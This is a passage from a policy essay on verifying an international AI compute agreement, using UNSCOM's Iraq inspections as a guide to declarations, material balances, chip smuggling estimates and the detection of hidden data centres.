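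The affair also gave other governments a reason to refuse similar access. The Intercept cited it in defence of Iran, whose 2015 nuclear agreement did not allow surprise inspections everywhere.

### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a general theory on this problem. Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each period the secret effort has a chance λ of succeeding. If it does not succeed, the monitor has a chance τ of detecting it. *G* is what the arming state would gain from success, compared with what it would get if caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the value that an agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and therefore the most that the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the state will comply if

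(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. The more valuable a successful violation would be, the larger the share of failed attempts the monitor must detect. With the invented figures λ = 0.1, *S* = 10 and *k* = 1, the monitor must detect at least 22 per cent of failed attempts if *G* is 40, and at least 67 per cent if *G* is 80.

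But closer inspection can also reveal the inspected state's vulnerabilities. Past some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by using what it has learned, either to attack or to build up its own arms, than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state will not allow that much openness, so an agreement is possible only if detecting violations requires less.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors in Iraq could not get the access they needed without exposing secrets that kept Saddam safe. American intelligence had missed much of the nuclear programme before 1991, so the United States needed intrusive inspections, but it was also supporting coup plotters. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Organization both concealed weapons and protected him. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq obstructed inspections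 mostly at sites where possible weapons work overlapped with Saddam's security, and that Saddam and his officials discuss the danger to the government on captured recordings.

This explains the later disputes better than the earlier ones, because Iraq was hiding calutrons and a weapon design in 1991 and a biological programme until 1995. It is also hard to accept Coe and Vaynman's claim that without the fear of exposure Iraq would have had no reason to refuse full inspection, and the war would not have happened. They assume that Washington would have settled for disarmament, although its stated policy from 1998 was to change Iraq's government. They cite the Iraq Survey Group's success to show that inspectors could have learned enough, but that group searched a country under occupation.

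### Daley's extension to AI

Daley applies the argument to data centres. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data they exchange. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its research. Even a series of brief compliance reports might show the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from data its rival has stored.

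He thinks these fears could escalate. A state worried about espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which worry the first state more. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Iraq went through a similar cycle after 1996, although its earlier lies gave other governments a much better reason for doubt than fear of espionage alone would have.

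Daley proposes a requirement he calls "filterability". Monitoring equipment and rules should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. UNSCOM's radio operation would not have met this requirement. Its scanners picked up weapons orders and presidential security communications together, so someone had to sort them afterwards. From 1998 the United States, the government most interested in the presidential security communications, did the sorting, and neither UNSCOM nor Iraq could check what it kept. A data centre that trains commercial models for part of the week and processes intelligence for the rest would raise the same problem.

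### Access that nobody can impose

One objection to the comparison is that no one could force Iraq's terms on the United States or China. Tucker wrote in 1996 that the Iraq inspections were far more intrusive than any negotiated system could be because a victor had imposed them. Even negotiated inspections have since become rarer. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, concludes that verified agreements need mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, and that the opportunity has passed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes monitoring mainly by satellite and other remote sensing, noting that Russia opposes intrusive inspections.

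The objection does rule out some of what UNSCOM did. An AI inspectorate could not count on a right to enter any building or end a standoff by having the Security Council threaten force, since the United States and China can both veto Council resolutions. The penalty for refusing access would have to be the loss of something else the state valued, such as the other side's continued compliance.

Coercion was also less effective than the terms of May 1991 suggest. Keiger (2006), in *Iraq post-1991*, compares UNSCOM with the Allied commission that inspected Germany after the First World War. Each lasted barely seven years and was hampered by disputes among the victors and a lack of independent intelligence.

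In August 2002 the Carnegie collection proposed more coercive inspections as an alternative to invading Iraq. Jessica Mathews, the Carnegie Endowment's president, and Charles Boyd, a retired American general, called for a multinational force to escort inspectors into any site. It would include armoured cavalry on the Jordanian border, an air-mobile brigade or two in eastern Turkey, and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Iraqi aircraft and troops around a site would have to stay where they were during an inspection. If Iraq obstructed the inspectors, an invasion would follow, but the United States would promise not to invade while inspections were working.

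The Council never created this force. Inspectors did return that November under the threat of war, which supports the plan's premise that Saddam responded to such threats. But Boyd wanted a force small enough not to look like an invasion army, yet able to become one quickly, so everything the inspectors learned about Iraqi defences would have been useful to the troops waiting at the border. Mathews recognised part of the danger and urged Washington not to use the force's access for unrelated purposes, but Iraq would have had only Washington's promise that it wouldn't.

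The other lessons of the standoffs and the spying do not depend on who imposed the terms. In any country, evidence can disappear while inspectors wait for access, and secret military work can share a building with what they need to see. A government that supplies inspectors with staff, equipment or analysis may use the inspections to gather its own intelligence. If anything, these problems would be worse in an AI agreement, because the United States and China have more secrets to protect than Iraq had and could withdraw from the agreement.

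States have occasionally negotiated inspections that protect their secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. Coe and Vaynman describe how the two sides agreed on narrower inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Each would admit inspectors to only one missile production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty Americans then lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

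The INF Treaty is a better model for AI than the Iraq inspections in one important respect, because each side could inspect the other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspect each other, without an independent inspectorate, under 95 per cent of the inspection provisions in bilateral treaties. Neither side has to believe that the other's inspectors are neutral. However, the INF negotiators could agree on a short list of factories to inspect and an object of known size to look for. Negotiators on AI would have to find something equally narrow to inspect.

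### Checking without seeing everything

Cryptography may help inspectors check a training run while protecting the operator's secrets. During the run, the operator could regularly compute hashes of its records and saved copies of the model, and give the hashes to the inspectors. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, but does not reveal what the file contains. The inspectors could later choose some segments of the run at random. The operator would have to produce the matching files, and computers would repeat those segments to check whether they gave the declared result, allowing for small numerical differences between chips.

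This could provide a lot of assurance with little disclosure. If an operator had falsified 1 per cent of a run's segments, a random check of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300). But a hash only proves that a file has not changed since the operator handed over the hash, not that the operator recorded everything or that no other run took place.

Somebody also has to repeat the computation, using files that would be among the company's most valuable secrets. One suggestion is to do this in a facility that both states trust, from which only the result could leave. Both would need to examine the building and its computers beforehand, because the equipment could be used for spying. If the March 1999 report was right, American technicians turned UNSCOM's camera-monitoring equipment into a listening device. Yet the more closely a state can examine the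 equipment, the more it may learn about how to make it give false results. No two rival states have run such a facility for AI.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so it might remove the need to hand over some files. Daley points out that this guarantee holds only under stated assumptions and covers only what the proof itself reveals. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it is conjecture that a whole monitoring system could protect its secrets against a hostile state.

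If the records look wrong, inspectors may still need to visit. Daley's proposed secretariat would then ask for managed access, in which the inspected state can cover equipment, restrict routes or offer other evidence, as long as the inspectors' question is answered. States have used managed access for other weapons but not for AI data centres, and it takes time. Under Iran's 2015 agreement, a dispute over an undeclared site could last 24 days: 14 for Iran to satisfy the inspectors, seven for a commission to vote and three for Iran to comply. That is a week longer than inspectors waited outside Iraq's Agriculture Ministry. Deleted files may leave no trace, unlike uranium, which can remain detectable after a clean-up. An AI agreement that allows such delays would therefore have to secure the records before any dispute over access begins.

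Under many treaties, one state must accuse another before a challenge inspection can take place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states tend not to accuse a suspect that has a powerful protector. They propose a monitoring network that would track electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and automatically trigger an inspection when it detected an anomaly. UNSCOM could choose sites without a formal accusation, and by 1996 its own analysts identified most of the targets for surprise inspections. But governments still supplied much of the intelligence, so Iraq could always suspect that one of them had chosen the target. A trigger based on published rules and shared data would be harder to dismiss as a pretext.

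Nobody has tested such triggers on AI either, and false alarms could make them unworkable. If a network checked 500 data centres every day and one check in a thousand gave a false alarm, it would trigger about 180 needless inspections a year. Each inspection would expose some of a site's secrets, and the inspected state would have reason to demand a less sensitive trigger. If the rules were public, a state could also keep its violations just below the level that sets off an alarm.

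## Checking declarations against records, people and materials

A trigger of this kind would compare activity in a country with what its government had declared, so inspectors need a declaration first. Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its banned weapons and related facilities. A later resolution demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure". Iraq submitted three biological declarations under that title between May 1992 and August 1995, and all three were false.

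### Iraq's partial admissions

When inspectors proved that Iraq had left out a site or activity, Iraqi officials usually admitted the omission but insisted that nothing else remained. Tucker calls this "cheat and retreat". The officials generally began with a cover story and gave it up gradually when it failed. For example, they said that the uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya was for testing high-voltage transformers, and that the first calutrons inspectors saw were laboratory instruments.

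The biological declarations are the clearest example of the pattern. The table draws on UNSCOM's October 1995 report, issued as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), and on UNMOVIC's later history.

| Date | Iraq's account of its biological work | What inspectors had by then |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | No weapons programme | No inspections yet |
| August 1991 | Military research at one site, Salman Pak | A first biological team in Iraq |
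| May 1992 | A small defensive research programme with ten staff | Suspicions about a factory at Al Hakam |
| March 1995 | The same | Evidence of large imports that Iraq could not explain |
| 1 July 1995 | An offensive programme that made two agents in bulk, but no weapons | A published finding that 17 tonnes of bacterial growth media was missing |
| 4 August 1995 | The same, now in writing | The same |
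| 17 August 1995 | More agents, more sites, and 191 filled bombs and warheads | The prospect of testimony from Hussein Kamel |

The March 1995 declaration contradicted so much of UNSCOM's information that UNSCOM saw no point in verifying it. In July a UNSCOM team read a draft of the next one and strongly advised Iraq not to submit it. Iraq submitted it anyway and withdrew it 13 days later. The August account also changed. Iraq first declared 166 biological bombs, but UNMOVIC's history gives the declared number as 157. UNSCOM was still evaluating the programme with experts in Vienna in March 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNSCOM Report on Iraq BW Programme* (1998).

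Iraq also bargained with its disclosures. At the end of May 1995, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz told Ekeus that Iraq wanted UNSCOM to state that the chemical and missile files were closed and that monitoring was working. It wanted the IAEA to make a similar statement on the nuclear file. Aziz said that if the prospects for lifting sanctions then looked good, Iraq would address the biological issue in late June.

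Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and wrote their declarations to match. As a result, Tucker reports, the declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. This agreement did not make either source more credible, as agreement between independent sources normally would, because the declarations followed the assessments. Iraq could safely leave out whatever the intelligence agencies had missed.

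UNSCOM and the IAEA responded by withholding some of what they knew. Iraqi officials then had to guess what they could safely omit, and a wrong guess would expose them. But the inspectors could not withhold everything, because they also had to convince the Security Council. In April 1995 UNSCOM published a detailed account of the missing growth media. Tucker credits UNSCOM's detective work with persuading the Council to keep sanctions in place, despite French and Russian pressure to lift them. But Iraq's July draft declaration gave new figures for the growth media it had used and the agents it had made, and UNSCOM strongly suspected that officials had adjusted them to account for the media it had reported missing.

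A government could use the same technique to test a declaration of data centres. Suppose American intelligence knew of ten data centres in China and kept the list secret. If China left out a fifth of its data centres at random, the chance that all ten would appear in its declaration would be 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. In practice, China would leave out the data centres it thought nobody had found. The test would therefore work only if China misjudged what the United States knew, and each use of the list in a dispute would reveal part of it.

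### What the false declarations revealed

The declarations still gave inspectors places to visit and statements to check. UNSCOM sent copies to about 60 governments, and some replied with intelligence on suspicious sites that Iraq had not declared. Inspectors also compared the declarations with each other and with outside evidence, and followed up the contradictions.

The best-known contradiction concerned staff. Iraq declared that its biological programme had employed ten people, who had written ten basic research papers. Iraqi officials could easily leave names off the declaration, but the people who remained did not make up a plausible organisation. UNSCOM noticed that there were senior officials and technical staff but no middle managers, and concluded that Iraq was hiding the names of many senior scientists. It eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians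 had worked on the programme.

Iraq may have taken the figure of ten people from the start of its programme. In August 1995 it said that ten people had been working on biological weapons at the end of 1985, before the programme moved to Salman Pak and expanded. If that is true, the earlier declarations had presented the programme's first months as the whole of it.

Equipment led to similar contradictions. UNSCOM had evidence that in 1989 Iraq bought four machines of a kind that can fill munitions with bacterial agents. Iraq admitted the purchase and said that bombing had destroyed the machines at Salman Pak during the war. But it had previously declared that it moved all the equipment out before the bombing began and lost none there.

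UNMOVIC eventually put the number of people directly involved in the chemical, biological and missile programmes at more than 2,000. It knew of most of them from documents and interviews. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, the agency that dealt with the inspectors, largely controlled access to them and often claimed that a person was dead or abroad.

An AI inspectorate could compare staff lists with declared work in the same way. If a laboratory declared only small experiments but employed enough engineers and managers for a large training run, inspectors would have reason to question the declaration. The method would be weaker against a secret military project whose staff had never appeared on a company's payroll. Baker and colleagues add that the value of interviews is limited by how well inspectors can detect lies.

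False declarations also took up much of the inspectors' time. UNSCOM needed a reliable inventory of Iraq's dual-use biological equipment before it could monitor changes, but Iraq's lists contradicted each other and Iraq moved items between inspections without saying so. From December 1994, UNSCOM therefore compiled much of the inventory itself, through intrusive inspections and audits of the ten sites where the information conflicted most. It planned to monitor about 80 sites but had the resources to monitor only a few.

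### The missing growth media

Materials gave UNSCOM a stronger check than names did. In a material balance, inspectors start with everything a state made or imported, subtract what it used, destroyed or still has, and seek an explanation for anything left over.

Iraq's declarations left few chemical munitions unaccounted for. Iraq declared that about 28,500 remained in January 1991. By its account, coalition forces destroyed 5,500 and Iraq itself destroyed 500, figures that inspectors could only partly verify. Inspectors supervised the destruction of another 22,000, and Iraq said it could not find the last 500, less than 2 per cent of the total. The starting figure depended on Iraq's statement that it had used more than 101,000 munitions in combat. An error of 1 per cent in that number would be about 1,000 munitions, twice as many as Iraq said it could not find.

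Growth media are nutrient mixtures for growing bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, and a weapons programme uses large amounts to produce agents such as anthrax. UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that an Iraqi import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988. In April 1995, UNSCOM reported that 22 tonnes were still in storage in Iraq and that it could not account for the other 17 (United Nations, 1995).

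Iraq said it had imported the media for hospitals. But by its own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year between 1987 and 1994. At that rate, the missing 17,000 kilograms would have lasted at least 85 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years, so the hospitals could have used at most about one tonne of the 39 before the guarantee ran out.

The packaging and types of media in the order were also wrong for hospitals. Growth media spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally receive it in packages of 0.1 to 1 kilogram, but the import agency had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The few types it ordered suited anthrax and botulinum bacteria but did not include the ones hospitals use most. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Health kept buying hospital media in small quantities. A few months after the agency bought 2.25 tonnes of two types, the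 ministry ordered a few kilograms of the same two.

Iraq said that buying media of these types and package sizes was a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had information that it bought more in 1989 and 1990. Iraq also said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals in several regions, and that rioters there had destroyed the media and the paperwork after the war. It said it had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. It had not used the 22 tonnes still in storage to replace the hospitals' losses. Iraq presented documents to show that the health authorities had received the media, then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

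UNSCOM told the Security Council in April that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the growth media to make biological weapons agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted it had produced such agents at Al Hakam. UNMOVIC attributes the admission to pressure from inspectors, who were investigating the growth media among other things. Tariq Aziz attributed it to encouraging parts of UNSCOM's June report, which said most of the chemical and missile work was complete. Both probably played a part, since Iraq wanted sanctions lifted and questions about the growth media were preventing that.

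The calculation worked partly because foreign suppliers had records that Iraq could not alter, and partly because legitimate use was tiny. If Iraqi hospitals had used 20 tonnes a year, a gap of 17 tonnes might have been a bookkeeping error. But inspectors could not tell from the missing media whether Iraq had put the agents into weapons, which Iraq continued to deny until after Hussein Kamel's defection.

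### When the figures add up but are false

A state can also falsify its figures to make a material balance add up. In 1992 Iraq declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 Scud-type missiles. UNSCOM learned in 1995 that the true number was 83. Iraq had invented the other six to hide that it was making its own engines for such missiles.

The chemical balance was wrong for a different reason. Some of the bombs and warheads that Iraq had declared as chemical weapons had actually held biological agents. Inspectors had counted real weapons, and in some cases examined their remains, but had recorded them under the wrong programme. Once Iraq admitted this, UNSCOM had to discard its figures for chemical munitions and the agent inside them. Documents obtained in August 1995 also showed that Iraq's main chemical weapons complex had made at least $100 million of undeclared purchases.

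Many of Iraq's figures were estimates or recollections, because Iraq had destroyed the records when it unilaterally destroyed its weapons. UNMOVIC concluded that such data left a "residue of uncertainty" that no material balance could remove. It found purchasing records more useful, because other people held copies. More than 200 foreign suppliers had provided important technology or materials for the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 branches of foreign banks had handled the payments. UNMOVIC wrote that purchases could point to an undeclared programme despite Iraq's efforts at concealment.

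### Estimating how many chips reached China

Inspectors can count AI chips much as they counted growth media, by comparing what a buyer received with what it still has. Bloomberg reporters made this comparison for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. They reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, though nobody has proved that they went to China.

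This case is one of the largest in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI of chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. The group estimated the total in two ways, one for each step of smuggling. Smugglers must get each chip out of the legal supply chain, and somebody must then sell it or pass it to a user in China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected smuggling cases from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never arrived, and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. It ran each calculation many times with different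 plausible values and combined the results, giving more weight to the first method.

| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving the legal supply chain | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all AI computing capacity in China at the end of 2025, and at the top of the range they would make up more than half.

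The main unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about 25 per cent is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If the known cases came to 300,000 chips and were all genuine, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and three million at 10 per cent. The two methods also share some cases, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

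On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). His testimony makes it hard to dispute that smuggling happens, but does not establish how much there is.

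### What a 95 per cent count would miss

Suppose that Epoch AI's median is correct and that inspectors find 95 per cent of the smuggled chips. The other 5 per cent would be 33,000 H100-equivalents. Assume also that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and that their owner can connect them well enough to run them together without a break for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. They would perform

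33,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

That is over a hundred times the ceiling of 10^24 in Scher and colleagues' draft. The hidden chips would reach the ceiling in less than a day. To keep computation below the ceiling for the full 100 days, inspectors could miss no more than about 290 chips, so they would have to find 99.96 per cent of the smuggled chips. Scattered chips would be slower because they would have to exchange data over ordinary networks.

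How much 33,000 hidden chips would matter depends on the agreement. If the smuggled chips are a third of China's total, the total is about two million, and 33,000 is less than 2 per cent of it. Under an agreement that only required notice of large training runs, a hidden project of that size would compete with much larger legal ones. Under a halt, it might have no competition, so even a small hidden stock could give its owner a decisive lead.

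Inspectors would also struggle to know that they had found 95 per cent of the chips. In this example they would have found 627,000, which is more than twice the low end of Epoch AI's range but only 39 per cent of the high end. If the high end were correct, nearly a million chips would still be hidden. UNSCOM could calculate how much growth media was missing because suppliers told it how much Iraq had bought. Inspectors counting AI chips would need a similarly reliable total, and estimates of smuggling cannot provide one.

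### Following chips from the factory

The best source for that total is the chip manufacturers' production records. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so an inspectorate could start with those records and follow each chip through the server maker and the buyer to a data centre. UNSCOM did something similar when it tagged dual-use equipment and required Iraq to report any transfer.

From 1996 the Security Council also required supplier governments to notify the UN of dual-use goods they exported to Iraq, and required Iraq to report the same goods as imports. Iraq stopped sending its notifications after the inspectors left, but the governments continued, so the UN still had part of the record. Iraq handed over its backlog in 2002.

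Paper records were not enough, however. Before 1991 Iraq had bought over 1,000 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons through brokers and false end-user certificates, which state who will use the goods and where. UNMOVIC concluded that export licences based on such certificates could not fully solve the problem without on-site checks of the goods. Mollman reports that American legislators now worry that Chinese companies obtain chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. An inspectorate would therefore have to check chips in third countries as well as in the two main parties.

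Production inside the inspected state is harder to count. China makes some of its own AI chips, and no foreign supplier has records of them to check against its declarations. Similarly, a count of imported missiles could not reveal the engines Iraq was making itself. Inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories, or at least records of the imported machines and materials they use.

Chips also break, so a dishonest owner could blame overheating for missing ones, as Iraq blamed rioters for its missing growth media. An agreement could require owners to keep failed chips until inspectors have checked their serial numbers.

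Counting chips in Chinese data centres would miss some of the computing available to Chinese companies. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers use over the internet, which American rules generally allow. An agreement that limits training runs would have to assign this computing either to the country where the chips are or to the customer's country.

### Balancing operations instead of chips

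Once inspectors know how many chips a data centre has, they can draw up a second balance for the computing work done. Multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second and by the time elapsed gives the maximum number of operations the site could have performed. Inspectors could then subtract the declared training runs, commercial use and idle time, and ask about the rest.

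This is difficult because chips rarely run at full speed, and their actual speed depends on the task. At the rate assumed above, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If inspectors could estimate that figure only to within 10 per cent, the error could be as much as 3.5 × 10^25 operations, enough for 35 training runs at Scher and colleagues' ceiling. Baker and colleagues say more research is needed on modelling how efficiently a given task should run and how much power it should draw.

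This balance also differs from the growth media case because legitimate use is so large. Data centres run AI models for paying customers all day, and a small percentage of that computing could be enough for a prohibited run. Inspectors would therefore need to measure legitimate use accurately, whereas UNSCOM needed only a rough figure for Iraqi hospitals.

### Model weights and algorithms

Neither balance applies to model weights or algorithms. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors cannot detect a copy by looking for a shortage. They could require a developer to register every copy, but a single unregistered copy could be used to make any number of others.

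Iraq declared that it had imported 103 vials of bacterial strains. It had used 13 and handed over the other 90 unopened. Scientists can grow large quantities of an agent from one vial, and UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body, considered it virtually impossible to account for all the cultures that Iraq might have grown from the opened vials and distributed around the country. It instead recommended monitoring for any new production or significant laboratory research. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor the chips needed to train a copied model further or run it on a large scale.

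An algorithm is even harder to check, because a researcher can remember it. Inspectors might learn from interviews and documents that a laboratory had developed a better training method, but no inventory could show that everyone had given it up.

### Records to secure at the start

UNSCOM spent years trying to reconstruct records that Iraq had destroyed, hidden or forged. An AI agreement should therefore secure the important ones before either state has much time to change them:

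- production and shipping records from chip makers and server manufacturers, with serial numbers;
- customs, payment and resale records, including those of brokers in third countries;
- inventories of data centres, with every repair, failure and disposal;
- contracts for the use of chips abroad;
- logs of the work that large clusters have done, and records of their power consumption;
- staff lists, organisation charts and payrolls, including those of contractors;
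- a register of the most capable existing models and of every known copy.

The first two would be the most valuable, because companies and governments outside the inspected state hold many of the same records. The register of models would be the weakest, since inspectors would have little to compare it with.

The inspectorate would not need to read all of this at once. A state could keep its more sensitive records at home under seal and give inspectors a hash of each file, so that they could detect any later change. The original might be false, so the inspectorate would also have to compare a sample with outside records at the beginning, while discrepancies were still easy to investigate.

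First declarations will contain honest mistakes as well as lies. In Iraq, each correction discredited earlier declarations and gave the Security Council another reason to keep sanctions, so officials had an incentive to admit as little as possible. An AI agreement could give both states a few months to correct their declarations without penalty. A government determined to hide a project would probably not disclose it then. But if inspectors later found an undeclared data centre, the government would have more trouble claiming it was an oversight.

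## Finding sites and projects that were not declared

Somebody would first have to find that data centre. UNSCOM had the right to enter any building in Iraq, but the country had many thousands of factories, warehouses and bunkers, and Tucker wrote that inspectors had never visited most of them. Suppose one of 10,000 buildings hides a weapons project and inspectors can search 500 a year. If they choose at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of finding the project within a year. If a tip narrows the possibilities to 50 buildings, they can search them all in about five weeks.

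### Where UNSCOM's leads came from

A few governments gave UNSCOM and the IAEA satellite photographs, drawings based on them and reports from defectors. Intelligence officials worried about exposing their sources, so UNSCOM's chairman and chief inspectors could look at the satellite photographs, but the staff could not keep them for analysis. The United States therefore lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, which began regular flights over Iraq in September 1991. UNSCOM chose what to photograph and received the developed film. Its analysts used the pictures to look for undeclared sites, plan inspections and check that nothing had restarted at places inspectors had already visited.

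Western intelligence officers in Bahrain spent several days briefing inspection teams on their way to Iraq, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023). Kelley, an American nuclear weapons engineer who was a deputy leader of the IAEA's Iraq team, writes that the officers told some American and British inspectors exactly what to look for and where. Experts on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, went in with the serial numbers of machines that foreign companies were known to have delivered.

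In New York, UNSCOM's Information Assessment Unit compared these leads with inspection reports and suppliers' records. Tucker thinks an inspectorate needs its own analysts and aircraft, partly so that other governments can believe its findings are independent.

Some of the leads were excellent. American intelligence led inspectors to the nuclear weapons documents they seized in September 1991, and those documents guided the IAEA's work for years. Other leads were wrong. In July 1991, satellite images seemed to show undeclared Scuds at a military base. A team left for Iraq within 48 hours and found that they were decoys. French military divers searched the Tigris for the water intakes of a reactor supposedly hidden under a housing complex, and found none. Because the inspectors had access, they could at least settle such questions quickly.

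Using a lead could also help Iraq. Inspectors showed Iraqi officials site drawings on which American analysts had numbered the buildings arbitrarily. The officials used the American numbers in their answers, then refused to explain how these matched the numbers in Iraq's own documents. Kelley says the inspectors worked hard to reconcile the two sets of numbers, often without success.

Leads also go out of date. According to Kelley, much of what governments told the inspectors in 2002 repeated ten-year-old suspicions that had long since been resolved. His colleagues concluded that the CIA had assigned nobody to Iraq after 1998 and that a new, inexperienced team was recycling old reports. Kelley is a harsh critic of the American case for war, but nobody has since found a revived nuclear programme to contradict him.

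### Iraq's watch on the inspectors

Iraq was also collecting intelligence on the inspectors. It bugged rooms, placed agents inside UNSCOM, tapped telephones and listened to UN radio traffic. People in government cars followed the inspectors and radioed ahead their direction. The inspectors took roundabout routes, but they found that someone had carefully cleaned out several sites before they arrived.

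UNSCOM was slow to respond, partly because the UN encourages its staff to share information. It eventually set up secure rooms, gave inspectors radio call signs to use instead of their names, and limited who could read inspection reports.

When the surprise inspections after 1992 kept finding nothing, UNSCOM could not easily tell whether a tip had been wrong, Iraq had been warned, or the material had long been gone. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty unless it could keep its targets secret from the American and Chinese intelligence services, which are far more capable than Iraq's were.

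### How Tarmiya misled the analysts

In 1991 American analysts had images of large saucer-shaped objects in Iraq that they could not identify. That June, a human source gave the IAEA information that helped identify them as the magnets of Iraq's calutrons. The United States had enriched uranium with calutrons in the 1940s, but few of its image analysts in 1991 knew anything about the method.

Iraq's engineers studied enrichment plants in other countries so that they could leave out the features an analyst would recognise. They also knew roughly what American satellites could see, because the United States had shared satellite images with Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War. Iraq bought its enrichment magnets, 4.5 metres across, as rough castings from a European foundry and finished them at home, so the order did not reveal their purpose.

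The main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, had no security fence and no visible electricity supply, which suggested to analysts that it was unimportant. It needed no fence of its own because it stood inside a large military zone. Its electricity came through an underground cable from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away. Filters would have removed radioactive traces from its waste once it was running.

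Tucker blames such errors partly on "mirror-imaging", the assumption that other countries use the same technology and standards as one's own. Each feature the analysts looked for was a reasonable sign of an enrichment plant, but Iraq could remove or hide it with some sacrifice. Analysts therefore have to judge a sign by how much the other side would have to sacrifice to remove or hide it.

### Power, cooling and construction at data centres

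The substation that served Tarmiya could have supplied about 115,000 H100s, based on the figure of roughly 130 megawatts per 100,000 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Hiding the power line would not be enough to hide a data centre that large, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which the operator would still have to release.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the signs of a data centre that an analyst can see from above, including substations, rows of backup generators, gas turbines with exhaust stacks, and cooling towers with large circular fans. Construction is easier to follow than operation because it visibly changes the site from month to month. In April 2025, for example, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates,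 announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations.

But analysts already knew where the Ajman site was. The Federation of American Scientists considers this kind of imagery poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. Cables can run underground, operators in hot countries often put substations indoors, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too. Most of the known visual patterns come from large American sites, so analysts run some risk of mirror-imaging here too.

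Epoch AI has tried to map the largest data centres from satellite images, building permits and other public records. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's catalogue covered about 15 per cent of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide by November 2025. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, whose true capacity may be half or double the estimate. The group was looking for large sites that mostly nobody had tried to hide, so the 15 per cent is not a detection rate for secret ones, but it does suggest how much work a complete survey would take.

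Size makes a great difference. The comparison below uses figures from *How to Catch a GPU*.

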